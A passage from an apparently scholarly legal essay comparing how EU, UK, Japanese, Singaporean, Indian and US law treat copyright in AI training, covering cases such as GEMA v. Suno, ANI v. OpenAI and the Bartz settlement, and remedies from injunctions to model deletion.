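Article 4 is open to anyone, including a company that mines for profit, so commercial AI developers rely on it. The developer must have lawful access to the work and must check whether the owner has opted out, or "reserved" the use in the directive's terms. If the owner has not opted out, the developer may copy the work and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

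Pages that anybody can open for free count as lawfully accessible, as do paywalled pages for those who have paid. But permission to play or read something doesn't always include access to a file of it. Suno, an American company whose software generates songs, took recordings from YouTube by stream-ripping, which gets round a technical lock to save a stream as a permanent file. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that, although anyone may play those recordings, the court decided in July 2026 that Suno had no lawful access because YouTube offered them only for streaming. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Advocate General Szpunar's opinion on *Like Company v. Google* would similarly not let developers use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get round technical protection.

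To opt out, the owner of a work on the public web must reserve the use in a machine-readable form. A valid reservation removes the exception for that work, so a developer needs a licence to copy it.

Article 4 therefore gives the owner a veto but no right to be paid. If a Hungarian newspaper does nothing, developers may mine its site and owe it nothing. If it opts out, a developer can either buy a licence or leave the newspaper out of its dataset, in which case the newspaper still earns nothing. The owner makes money only from material that a developer would rather buy than do without. A national paper with a century of archives may have such material, but a site with three hundred articles about one lake probably does not. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the developer starts with the entitlement and the owner can take it back by giving notice. Many people who own copyright in web pages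 have never heard of Article 4, so requiring owners to opt out greatly increases the amount of material developers get for free.

### Photographs in a dataset

The German photographer Robert Kneschke brought the first important case on how these exceptions apply to AI datasets. He sued LAION, the non-profit that created the image dataset LAION-5B, for downloading a preview of one of his photographs from a picture agency's website. LAION's software compared the picture with its caption to check whether they matched.

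The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. According to the law firm REVERA, the court relied on Article 3, finding that LAION had made the dataset for non-commercial scientific research, and did not decide whether Article 4 would also have applied. Kneschke had objected that AI companies used the dataset to make commercial products and had ties to LAION. The judges replied that LAION made the dataset free to everyone, and that Kneschke had not shown that any company controlled its research or had preferential access to the results.

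The ruling helps commercial developers less than it may seem to. LAION-5B doesn't include the pictures, so a company that trains on it has to make copies for its own business. The company can't rely on LAION's status as a research organisation and has to meet the conditions of Article 4, including the opt-out.

Kneschke's case also raised the question of whether a machine can read an opt-out written in ordinary English. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs from copying its pictures, but they did so in English rather than code. The Hamburg judges did not need to decide whether this was a valid opt-out, but they were inclined to think it was, because software can now interpret ordinary sentences. On this view, it would be odd to let developers build models that can interpret legal prose but excuse them when their software fails to interpret a website's terms. Bristows' *GEMA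 v Suno* calls this view of opt-outs "rightsholder-friendly".

The Hamburg appeal court upheld the dismissal in December 2025 and allowed Kneschke to take the case to Germany's highest civil court. It was stricter about opt-outs, finding that Kneschke hadn't shown that software in 2021, when LAION collected the pictures, could reliably recognise a reservation written in ordinary language. If this is right, a sentence that wasn't a valid opt-out in 2021 might be one in 2026, and an owner can't tell whether a reservation was valid without knowing when the developer copied the work. Szpunar's test is similar. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a website, and would accept written terms if current crawlers can interpret them reliably. Written terms are therefore risky for an owner who could use a more conventional signal.

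### Songs in a model

A developer can comply with Article 4 when collecting and analysing works and still produce a model that has memorised some of them. Two Munich Regional Court judgments concern this situation, both in cases brought by GEMA, the German collective management organisation for music.

*GEMA v. OpenAI* concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had given users large parts of them in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, not particular texts, and that users who ask for lyrics are responsible for the output. In November 2025 the judges rejected both arguments. They found that the lyrics ChatGPT produced were too long and too close to the originals to match by chance, so the models must have contained them, which they treated as a reproduction under German copyright law.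 They held that Article 4 didn't excuse it, since the exception only covers copies needed for analysis. OpenAI appealed, and according to Bristows the appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The same court went into more detail in *GEMA v. Suno*, decided on 31 July 2026. The case concerned the music, not the words, of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and Suno accepted that it had trained on them. Morrison Foerster explains that the judges divided the process into two phases. In the first, a developer extracts training material and converts it into a form a computer can process. Article 4 can cover those copies because they only prepare for the analysis and don't reduce the market for the songs. In the second, the model retains the songs in its weights. Article 4 doesn't cover those copies because they add nothing further to the analysis.

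Suno disputed the evidence of memorisation, saying that GEMA had steered the software towards the result it wanted. GEMA had entered prompts containing a song's title, its lyrics and a musical style, and had repeated them between four and 176 times, depending on the song. The judges answered that none of the prompts described a melody, harmony or rhythm, so the music must have come from the model. This seems right on whether the model contains the song, because repeating a request gives the model no new information about the tune. But someone who picks the best of 176 attempts will find a closer match than an ordinary user would, which matters for judging how much harm the outputs do. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that the judges rejected GEMA's separate claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, partly because a user might need so many tries to get one. Morrison Foerster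 expects the prompts to be a focus of any appeal.

If the Munich reading survives, an owner who never opted out can still object when a model has memorised the work. The opt-out would then matter mainly for works that a model was trained on but did not memorise. Developers would also have a legal reason to remove duplicates from their datasets, since models tend to memorise works that appear many times. But the reading depends on what a particular model contains. If a German judge found that a model stored none of the works, as the English judge did in the Getty case, there would be no second-phase copy to infringe copyright.

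### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the meaning of an EU directive for all member states, which the Hamburg and Munich courts could not. It has the opportunity to do so in *Like Company v. Google*. The Budapest court hearing the dispute asked it four questions, two about training and two about Gemini's answers. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the case will matter well beyond one Hungarian publisher because the judges could clarify how the TDM exceptions apply to AI.

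According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical in this dispute and has advised the judges not to answer them. If they agree, the court could give a binding answer on training only in another case. His conclusion that Article 4 generally permits training answers one of these questions, and he warned that some of his views on them were provisional.

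Szpunar's general rule may be compatible with the Munich judgments. It concerns using works to train a model, and the Munich judges also accept that Article 4 can cover the copies made to prepare for training. They disagree with developers about models that retain whole songs, which a court could treat as an exception to the rule.

An exception must also respect the three-step test in the copyright treaties, which limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudice the author. Copyright owners can argue that Article 4 fails the test now that developers buy training licences, because free mining takes away a normal source of income. Szpunar concludes that the test does not require a narrower reading. Schrepel (2026) notes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar accepts two of the owners'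 premises, that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce revenue from it. He also writes that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs. The opt-out makes Szpunar's conclusion easier to defend, since owners who want to sell licences can reserve the right and keep that market, but this defence is weaker for owners who don't know they have to opt out.

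Schrepel mainly criticises Szpunar for assuming too much about how the market works. He counts 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. The most important claim is that publishers, who can block scraping and sue over recognisable answers, are in "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles. Yet Szpunar observes a few points earlier that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may therefore lose its place in the search results, and with it most of its readers, while Google can answer users' questions from another newspaper. The objection applies mainly to retrieval, because for training Google offers a separate signal, Google-Extended, which a site can use and still appear in search results. Szpunar accepts this signal as a valid opt-out.

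The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, warned in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which multinational companies, mostly from outside Europe, sell AI as a service. The Society thought this would still leave open whether creators had consented and how the revenue should be divided.

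### The United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the 2019 directive and never adopted it. A UK exception from 2014 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company training a commercial model in London on British novels therefore normally needs a licence.

The British government tried to change this. In December 2024 it began consulting on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring a licence in every case, allowing all mining without an opt-out, or allowing commercial mining with an opt-out and new transparency duties. It preferred the last, which resembled Article 4. Only about 3 per cent of those who responded through the consultation website agreed, while 88 per cent wanted licences in every case. Anyone could respond, and creators had organised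 to do so, so the figures show the strength of the opposition more than the balance of public opinion. Parliament then passed a law requiring the government to report on the options, though ministers had resisted adding stronger duties to disclose training data. In the report, published in March 2026, the government dropped its preference for the opt-out exception, adopted no other option and left the law unchanged.

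Japan chose a much broader rule in 2018. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act permits anyone to use a work in any way if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments that the work expresses. A developer may therefore copy a novel to measure how often words occur together, because it isn't reading the novel for its story. The rule covers commercial training. Unlike Article 4, it has no opt-out and doesn't expressly require lawful access.

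The Japanese exception has two limits. First, it does not apply if one of the developer's purposes is to let people enjoy the expression in the works. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained in 2024 that this can happen when a developer trains a model on a particular set of works so that it will reproduce their creative expression. The exception may therefore cover training a general language model but not fine-tuning a model to redraw one illustrator's pictures. Second, the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. The agency's standard example is a database sold for data analysis, because a developer that copies it for free deprives the owner of a sale. The agency added that a technical block on crawlers may be a sign that a site's owner plans to sell such a database. A Japanese publisher has no right to opt out, but it can improve its position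 by offering its archive for sale as training data.

Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", which expressly includes using works as examples to improve a computer program, such as using pictures to train it to recognise pictures. Developers may train for profit, and a contract cannot override the exception. They need lawful access, so they may not bypass a paywall, and they generally may not use a copy they know to be pirated. They may not use the copies for anything else. A publisher can therefore charge a developer for access to its archive, but it cannot charge extra for training or forbid subscribers to use the works for data analysis.

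| Rule | Who may mine | Can the owner opt out? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural institutions | No | Scientific research, lawful access |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Yes | Lawful access |
| United Kingdom | Anyone doing non-commercial research | No | Lawful access |
| Japan | Anyone | No | No purpose of enjoying the expression, no unreasonable harm to the owner |
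| Singapore | Anyone | No | Lawful access, no other use of the copies |

None of these rules entitles copyright owners to payment for mining. Governments that want owners to be paid need a different rule, and Australia and India have proposed licences.

### Training in one country and selling in another

Copyright is territorial. A photographer owns separate national rights rather than one worldwide right, and each country's law applies to what people do there. AI developers can easily exploit this because they can put their servers almost anywhere. A developer can copy a British photograph in Virginia or Singapore, train a model there and then sell access to it in London. British law applies to what the developer does in London, but most of the copying has already happened abroad.

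Countries that allow training without permission affect the debate over copyright exceptions in every other country. Developers tell governments that strict rules will only drive training abroad. Creators reply that a government that gives in is abolishing their right in order to keep some data centres. The developers' prediction is plausible, since training depends more on electricity and chips than on being near users. But it doesn't show that a country has to relax its rules, because the country could instead regulate the models that companies bring in.

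*Getty Images v. Stability AI* shows how far existing law is from covering training done abroad. Stability AI is based in London, but Getty had to drop its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. In Delhi, where the news agency ANI is suing OpenAI, the company has argued that its training took place outside India.

Getty then relied on a British rule against importing or dealing in infringing copies, which Parliament wrote for goods such as pirated books printed abroad. An importer is liable if it knows or should know that the copies infringe, and a copy can count as infringing if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because training it in the United Kingdom would have required copying the photographs there without permission. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted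 that the rule can apply to something intangible, such as a set of weights. But she held that an infringing copy must still be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion was not one because it had never stored the photographs.

British law therefore did not cover the copies made abroad during training or the model itself. Getty's appeal is about the model. If Getty's reading prevails, a developer that trained abroad without a licence would face a claim whenever it brought the model into the United Kingdom, regardless of what the model had memorised. Under the judge's reading, an owner must first prove memorisation. Getty has also sued Stability AI in the United States, where the company can rely on fair use.

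In *GEMA v. Suno*, the Munich judges could apply German law to the memorised songs because versions of Suno's models were stored on German servers. They also ruled on the training itself, which had taken place in the United States. Bristows describes this as the first European ruling to hold a company liable for training conducted entirely outside the EU. The judges applied American law to the training because, as SKW Schwarz explains, EU rules on which country's law applies require a German court to judge copying in the United States by American law. They refused to appoint an expert and determined the American law themselves, using American cases and the library of a research institute in Munich.

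The judges concluded that Suno's training was not fair use and that all four factors counted against Suno. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because GEMA, unlike the plaintiffs in those cases, had shown that the outputs closely resembled the works. They also considered Suno's service a substitute for the originals and counted its evasion of YouTube's lock against it. They ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training within the United States.

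Few copyright owners could repeat this. Bristows points out that the judges took jurisdiction over the American training under a German statute that helps only collective management organisations, so a publisher or record label suing alone could not have used it. The fair use reasoning depends on outputs that are similar to the copyrighted works, so it wouldn't help against a model that doesn't produce them. The judgment is also open to appeal, and a German court can't make an American one enforce its orders, though it can put pressure on a company that wants German customers.

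### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses access to the European market more directly. Its Article 53 applies to anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage over competitors by training under laxer copyright rules. The EU similarly sets conditions for selling imported toys, though it has no power over the foreign factories that make them. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

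Lawyers disagree about how much this requires of a developer that trained abroad. The sentence about training in other countries appears only in the preamble, which helps judges interpret the Act but cannot create a duty. The binding text requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A developer can argue that EU copyright law never applied to copies it made in Virginia, so its policy need not mention them. Lawyers who favour the wider reading answer that the binding text expressly names opt-outs, and that the duty would achieve little if developers could escape it by renting servers in another country.

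The wider reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but it has an awkward result. A developer copying articles in Tokyo, as Japanese law permits, would have to respect a Hungarian newspaper's opt-out if it later wanted to sell the model in Europe. Defenders can say that the developer is free to ignore the opt-out and stay out of the European market. That is a realistic choice for a small Japanese company, but hardly for a developer that sells the same model everywhere.

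The duty is also difficult for copyright owners to use. The Commission enforces it, and the Act gives owners no express right to damages from a provider that ignored an opt-out. An owner who wants money still has to bring a copyright claim, which raises the problem of territoriality again.

Suno tried to use the Act as a defence in Munich, arguing that a provider meets all its copyright obligations by publishing the summary of training data that Article 53 also requires. Morrison Foerster reports that the judges disagreed. In their view, the Act creates no new copyright exception, and listing scraped works in a summary does not make the scraping lawful. They also cited the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which states that following the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law. A provider whose copyright policy satisfies the Commission may therefore still lose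 a German lawsuit because its model has memorised a song.

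## Whether a court can make an owner accept payment for an infringing use

A developer that has infringed copyright can't make the use lawful by sending the owner money. The exclusive right includes the right to refuse, so the owner can return the money, sue, and ask for an injunction (a court order to stop the use). The owner doesn't need a good reason to refuse. Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw to a would-be competitor, and the novelist J. D. Salinger turned down everyone who wanted to film *The Catcher in the Rye*. In *Stewart v. Abend* (1990), the US Supreme Court accepted that authors may withhold all their works for as long as the copyright lasts.

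The right to refuse also lets owners who are willing to sell charge more. Suppose removing a publisher's articles would cost a developer $10 million, and a license for such articles normally costs $50,000. A publisher that can get an injunction can ask for up to $10 million. If the court will only order the developer to pay the normal fee, the developer has no reason to offer more and little reason to ask before copying. The exclusive right then works much like Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule, even though the statute hasn't changed.

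A legislature can openly remove a copyright owner's right to refuse by enacting a statutory licence, and a court can do something similar in a single case through its choice of remedy.

### Injunctions in the United States

American judges decide case by case whether an infringer has to stop. The leading decision, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), concerned a patent on an electronic marketplace. MercExchange had licensed its patents to other companies but couldn't agree terms with eBay. A jury found that eBay had infringed, but the trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and didn't run a marketplace itself. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that courts should nearly always grant an injunction after finding infringement.

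The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. An owner who wants a permanent injunction has to show that:

- it has suffered an irreparable injury
- money would not adequately compensate for that injury
- an injunction is justified by the balance of hardship between the two sides
- an injunction would not harm the public interest

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court already treated copyright the same way, since the Copyright Act provides only that judges "may" grant injunctions. The justices disagreed about how often owners should get them. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that judges had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases since the early 19th century, because a right to exclude people is hard to protect with money. Justice Anthony Kennedy was more worried about firms that make their money mainly from licence fees. He wrote that when an invention is a small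 component of a product, its owner can use the threat of an injunction to extract an exorbitant price, and that money may be enough in such cases.

Kennedy's argument helps developers because any one book or article is a tiny component of a language model. But it fits them imperfectly. Kennedy was writing about companies that only sell licences, whereas a newspaper publishes news. And while a company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists, a developer copies works on purpose and could have left a particular publisher out, so it is partly responsible for the cost of removing that publisher's work later.

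The four-part test can make it harder for owners who want to be paid to get an injunction. In a fair use dispute, an American publisher benefits from showing that it sells training licences, because the court may then count lost fees as market harm. When the publisher asks for an injunction, those same sales suggest that money would compensate it. The Supreme Court has rejected the idea that willingness to license always rules out an injunction, but an author who would not license at any price can argue more convincingly that money would not make up for losing control of the work.

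Even that author has to prove the harm. In *Salinger v. Colting* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York considered an unauthorised sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye*. It thought Salinger would probably win on infringement but set aside a preliminary injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm. The judges hearing the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI have to follow that decision. In California, Judge Lee refused the music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic in *Concord* because they had not shown irreparable harm.

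### Tasini and the missing articles

*New York Times v. Tasini* (2001) is the closest Supreme Court precedent for a large body of text assembled without every author's consent. Six freelance journalists had sold 21 articles to the *New York Times* and two other publications between 1990 and 1993. Their contracts didn't mention databases, but the publishers licensed the text to the database NEXIS and to a maker of CD-ROMs. The Court held that the publishers and the database companies had infringed the freelancers' copyright.

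The publishers had warned that such a ruling would be "devastating" and would leave holes in the electronic record of history. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg answered that the ruling need not lead to an injunction. The two sides could reach an agreement, and the courts and Congress could draw on existing ways of paying authors, such as the blanket licences that cover whole catalogues of music. FindLaw's *The New York Times and Napster* read this as implying that a judge could make freelancers license their work as long as they were paid, and called that surprising for a court that usually defends property. This reading goes somewhat beyond what Ginsburg wrote, since she mentioned agreement first and left the remedy to the trial court.

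Before a judge chose a remedy, the *Times* offered freelancers the chance to keep their articles in the databases if they gave up any claim to payment, and began removing about 115,000 articles by the rest. The freelancers had won their case, but that didn't oblige the *Times* to buy the rights to their articles. An AI developer that loses in court can likewise drop the owner's works from its next dataset.

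Tasini is a less helpful guide to models that already exist. A database company can delete one article without affecting the others, but nobody can reliably remove one article's influence from the weights of a finished model. A judge applying the four-part test therefore has more reason to refuse an injunction against a trained model than against a dataset or a retrieval system, from which the developer can quickly remove a publisher's articles.

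### Continuing royalties

If a judge refuses an injunction and the infringer carries on, the owner could sue again every few years. To avoid repeated lawsuits, American courts sometimes order a continuing royalty, a payment for each future use. In *Paice v. Toyota* (2007), a jury had found that Toyota's hybrid cars infringed a patent, and the trial judge let Toyota keep selling them if it paid the patent owner $25 per car. The appeals court for patent cases accepted that a judge may order such a royalty, but it sent the case back because the trial judge had not explained the $25 figure. It also said the order differed from a compulsory licence, which is open to anyone who meets its conditions, because the order applied only to Toyota.

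In the copyright case *Stewart v. Abend*, an appeals court in California also suggested payment instead of a ban. A studio had continued to exploit Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* after losing its rights in the short story it was based on. The court found infringement but thought a ban would be a great injustice, because much of the film's success came from Hitchcock and the actors. The Supreme Court agreed that the studio had infringed but did not rule on the remedy. A developer could similarly argue against a ban on a model because a novel contributed something to it, but other texts, engineers and computers contributed a great deal.

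A serious objection to continuing royalties for AI training is that Congress has written several statutory licences into the Copyright Act, including one for cover versions of songs, but none for training. A judge who lets a developer keep using a work for a fee gives that one developer a licence that Congress chose not to enact. The judge would also have to pick a unit of payment. Toyota's cars were easy to count, but a model may answer a billion questions without anyone knowing which answers drew on the owner's work.

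An American court can in effect make an owner accept payment, but only after a lawsuit, only from that defendant, and only if the owner fails the four-part test, so a developer can't count on this when it starts training.

German law gives owners a stronger position. A German court that finds a continuing copyright infringement normally orders the infringer to stop, and the owner doesn't have to prove irreparable harm. The German statute has an exception close to a forced sale. An infringer may pay compensation instead of stopping if stopping would do it disproportionate harm and the owner can reasonably be expected to accept the money. The payment then counts as the owner's consent. But the exception covers only infringers who acted neither intentionally nor negligently. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich judges considered OpenAI at least negligent and refused it a six-month grace period.

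### ANI v. OpenAI

The Delhi High Court has considered the same conflict at an earlier stage of a lawsuit. ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in November 2024 and asked for an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from storing or using its articles until the trial was over. Amit Bansal (2026), in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC*, refused the injunction on 24 July 2026. In deciding such a request, an Indian judge considers whether the claimant has a plausible case, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and whether the claimant faces harm that money can't repair. In intellectual property cases, the judge also considers the public interest. Bansal found against ANI on every point.

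He accepted that storing articles for training, even temporarily, is reproduction. But Indian law permits fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research", and he took the provisional view that OpenAI's storage qualified. According to *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, by the Indian law firm Intepat, he reasoned that a company's use can be private and that OpenAI's was, since only the models had access to the stored articles. He also thought that research no longer has to be done by humans. He found the dealing fair because ANI had shown no lost subscribers or revenue and the technology benefits the public.

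That is a generous reading of "private", because OpenAI stores the articles in private to build a product that it sells to the public. In its appeal, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026), ANI argues that Indian law lists specific exceptions rather than providing an open-ended fair use defence like the American one, and that this exception doesn't cover large-scale commercial exploitation. On the commercial point, Bansal said that the legislature had expressly excluded commercial uses in other parts of the list but not in this one.

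Bansal's reasons for refusing the injunction would matter even if ANI overturned the fair dealing finding. In October 2024, ANI had offered OpenAI a licence to all its content for $7.5 million. From this, Bansal concluded that money could compensate ANI, whereas it might not compensate OpenAI for an injunction. ANI could also have blocked OpenAI's crawlers but had not. When ANI objected that its articles also appear on its subscribers' websites, he replied that the subscribers could block the crawlers too.

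An owner who names a price may therefore weaken its claim to an injunction, as Intepat warns. The inference is reasonable for ANI, which sells news to anyone who will pay and had named a price for its whole archive. It would be harsh as a general rule, because owners who try to negotiate would be worse off than owners who sue without writing first. The *eBay* judges were more careful on this point.

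Bansal also wrote that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from multiple sources, and that an injunction would hurt Indian developers and millions of Indian ChatGPT users, many of whom don't pay. He was right that a developer could not bargain with every owner on the web. But ANI had asked for an order about its own articles, and it pointed out that OpenAI had already bought licences from comparable news agencies. The viability argument suits a legislature choosing a rule for everybody better than a court deciding a dispute between one agency and one developer. The best reason for applying it anyway came from the industry group Broadband India Forum, which argued that one injunction would set off others.

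The harm to users would depend on what the order covered. OpenAI told the court that it had already blocked ANI's website from both training and retrieval, apparently with little harm to users. An order to stop offering models trained on ANI's articles would harm them more. ANI had asked OpenAI to delete its works "in whatever form" it held them. OpenAI objected that deletion would give ANI its final remedy before the trial and would conflict with a duty under American law to preserve the training data.

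The ruling rests on a narrow set of facts. ANI's examples of copied articles were published after the models' training data ended, so Bansal could rely only on OpenAI's admission that it had stored some of ANI's work at least temporarily. ANI had not alleged that OpenAI used pirated copies or bypassed a paywall. Whether the models memorised articles is a matter for the trial, and Bansal wrote that nothing in his decision would affect the final outcome. In September, two appeal judges asked OpenAI to respond to ANI's appeal and set the next hearing for 5 December 2026.

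Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* contrasts the ruling with an Indian government committee's proposal to give developers automatic access to works in return for royalties. Bansal didn't order OpenAI to pay anything. If a court refuses an injunction because the owner can be compensated, the owner still has to win at trial to be paid. A final finding of fair dealing would leave ANI with nothing. Bhalla and Singhal's *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms* concludes that the decision reduces the pressure on developers to license from Indian publishers.

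### What an infringer pays in the United States

An owner who can't get an injunction depends on damages to make the developer take the right seriously. American law lets the owner claim either its actual loss plus any profit the infringer made from the work, or statutory damages, which are set within legal limits and don't require proof of loss. Statutory damages ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 for each work. The upper limit rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the lower limit falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing.

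The court counts works and not copies, so a developer that copied a novel forty times pays once. Developers copy so many different works that the totals are enormous anyway. For 500,000 registered works they would be:

| Award per work | Position in the range | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $375 million |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $15 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $75 billion |

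The highest total is 200 times the lowest, and a jury has wide discretion to choose a figure in between. A developer can argue that it didn't infringe wilfully because it honestly believed training was fair use, but that argument is harder to make about downloading from a pirate library. A court would probably reduce an award of $75 billion, but few companies would want to take that risk. This uncertainty gives owners bargaining power that an injunction might not, but only for works that were registered in time.

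### Unregistered web pages

An owner can claim statutory damages and lawyers' fees only if it registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. This condition also applies to foreign owners, even though they can sue without registering.

Suppose a blogger published an article in January 2022, a developer's crawler copied it in March 2023, and she registers it in 2026. She can then sue, but she can claim only her actual loss and the developer's profit from her article. Her loss is a licence fee for one web page, which might be a few cents, and nobody can say how much profit a model earned from one page among billions. A federal lawsuit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the developer uses the article again next year, her registration may still not let her claim more, because American courts tend to treat repeated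 infringement by the same defendant as having begun with the first copy.

Registration has become easier. Since 2024 the publisher of a news website has been able to register a month of updates in one application, and a writer can register up to 50 short online pieces together. This helps a newspaper with a lawyer on staff protect itself against later copying, but it does not help with pages that developers have already collected, and most people who write on the web have never thought of registering anything. The US small claims board for copyright can award limited statutory damages even for works registered late, but a developer can opt out of any case brought there.

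The freelancers' dispute with the publishers shows how little unregistered works can be worth in a settlement. After *Tasini*, publishers and database companies agreed to pay up to $18 million to a much larger group of freelance writers than had sued in that case. The settlement paid the least for unregistered articles, which were the great majority, and would have cut those payments first if claims exceeded the limit. In 2011 an appeals court rejected the deal because nobody had separately represented the writers who had only unregistered articles.

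### The Bartz settlement

The largest payment so far in an American AI case follows the same pattern. Anthropic had won on the training claim but still faced a trial over its library of pirated books, and it settled for $1.5 billion in August 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approves a settlement that pays the owners of books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries and that have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. The owner must have registered the book within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Removing duplicates and books that failed these conditions reduced the seven million pirated files to 482,460 works. Three Italian publishers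 and others asked the court to widen the list, but it declined. Owners of books left off the list receive nothing but keep any claims they had.

The settlement pays about $3,000 per work before costs and lawyers' fees, and an author and a publisher often share that sum. It is four times the minimum for statutory damages and a fiftieth of the maximum. By April 2026, owners had claimed money for 91 per cent of the works. Only 350 valid requests to leave the settlement arrived on time, and 54 people objected or commented. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the approval.

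In the settlement, the owners gave up claims about what Anthropic did with their books before 25 August 2025, including copying them for training. They kept every claim about Claude's output and about anything Anthropic does after that date. Anthropic bought no licence, though many people describe the settlement as payment for training. To train its next model on one of these novels, it must reach an agreement with the owner or rely on fair use, for instance by buying a copy and scanning it. The $3,000 therefore reflects the risk of going to trial over piracy and is weak evidence of what a willing author would charge for training.

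Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files and the copies it made of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025), but this requirement does not cover the models it has already trained. For an author who wanted the money, the settlement was a good result compared with the risk of losing. An author who objected to the use itself was paid and had a file deleted, but could have sought more only by leaving the settlement and suing alone.

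### The Google Books settlement

A broader settlement might have given a developer permission for future use as well. Google sought this for its book-scanning project before it won on fair use in 2015. Authors and publishers sued over the scanning in 2005 and agreed with Google in 2008 on a $125 million settlement, which was later amended. It would have let Google sell online access to entire out-of-print books, with 63 per cent of the revenue going to the owners through a registry set up to find and pay them. Owners who did nothing would have been included.

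Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. The lawsuit concerned scanning and short snippets, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books in future. Many affected owners had never heard of the case and might be impossible to find, and Chin didn't think their silence should count as a licence. He considered unclaimed books a matter for Congress. He also worried that Google, having copied books without permission, would be rewarded with a collection that no competitor could lawfully match. He suggested that most of the objections would disappear if the settlement covered only owners who chose to join.

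The settlement would have given readers access to millions of books that nobody was selling, and paid authors who were earning nothing from them. Congress has still not passed a law on such books. But Chin's objections apply even more strongly to a settlement that licensed the whole web for AI training, because website owners are harder to find than authors and much less likely to read a legal notice.

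*Bartz* avoided this problem by covering only past infringements of a fixed list of books, so lawyers could send notices about nearly every book. An American class action can therefore resolve past infringements on a very large scale, but it is a poor way to get lasting permission from owners who never reply.

### Destroying a trained model

The most drastic remedy is an order to delete the model. In its final judgment, a US court can order the destruction or "other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to make them. Congress was thinking of printing plates and film negatives. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models and training datasets that include its work.

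The newspaper would first have to prove infringement and then show that the statute covers the model. If the weights have memorised its articles, the newspaper can argue that they are an infringing copy, and also that they are like a printing plate because they can produce more copies on request. Both arguments are much weaker for a model that can't reproduce the articles. An owner might still argue that the developer shouldn't profit from an unlawful act, but the statute covers copies and the means of making them, not everything a company learned from them.

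Even then, the judge can refuse to order the model deleted. A large model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, uses works by millions of other people, and may have many users who did nothing wrong. These are good reasons to refuse when the plaintiff owns a thousandth of the training data. They are weaker if the model was built mainly from pirated works or is used mainly to imitate the plaintiff's catalogue. If courts never ordered expensive models deleted, developers would have a reason to spend heavily before anyone could sue.

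The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has shown that such orders are possible. In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum agreed with the agency to delete face recognition models it had developed with customers' photos. But the case was about deceiving customers, not copyright, and Everalbum was a small company without thousands of other businesses relying on its models.

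"Other reasonable disposition" allows a milder order. A judge could order a developer to delete the training files, filter the model's output for the plaintiff's text, and leave the works out of the next version. Because developers replace their main models often, leaving the works out of the next version would give most owners much of what they want within a year or so, at a small fraction of the cost. Filters are less satisfactory. They can stop a chatbot from printing a song's lyrics, but a determined user may bypass them, and any copy of the lyrics in the model's weights remains there.

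None of this works well for an openly released model. A court can order Meta to delete its own copies of a Llama model, but it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

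## How websites state and enforce terms for crawlers

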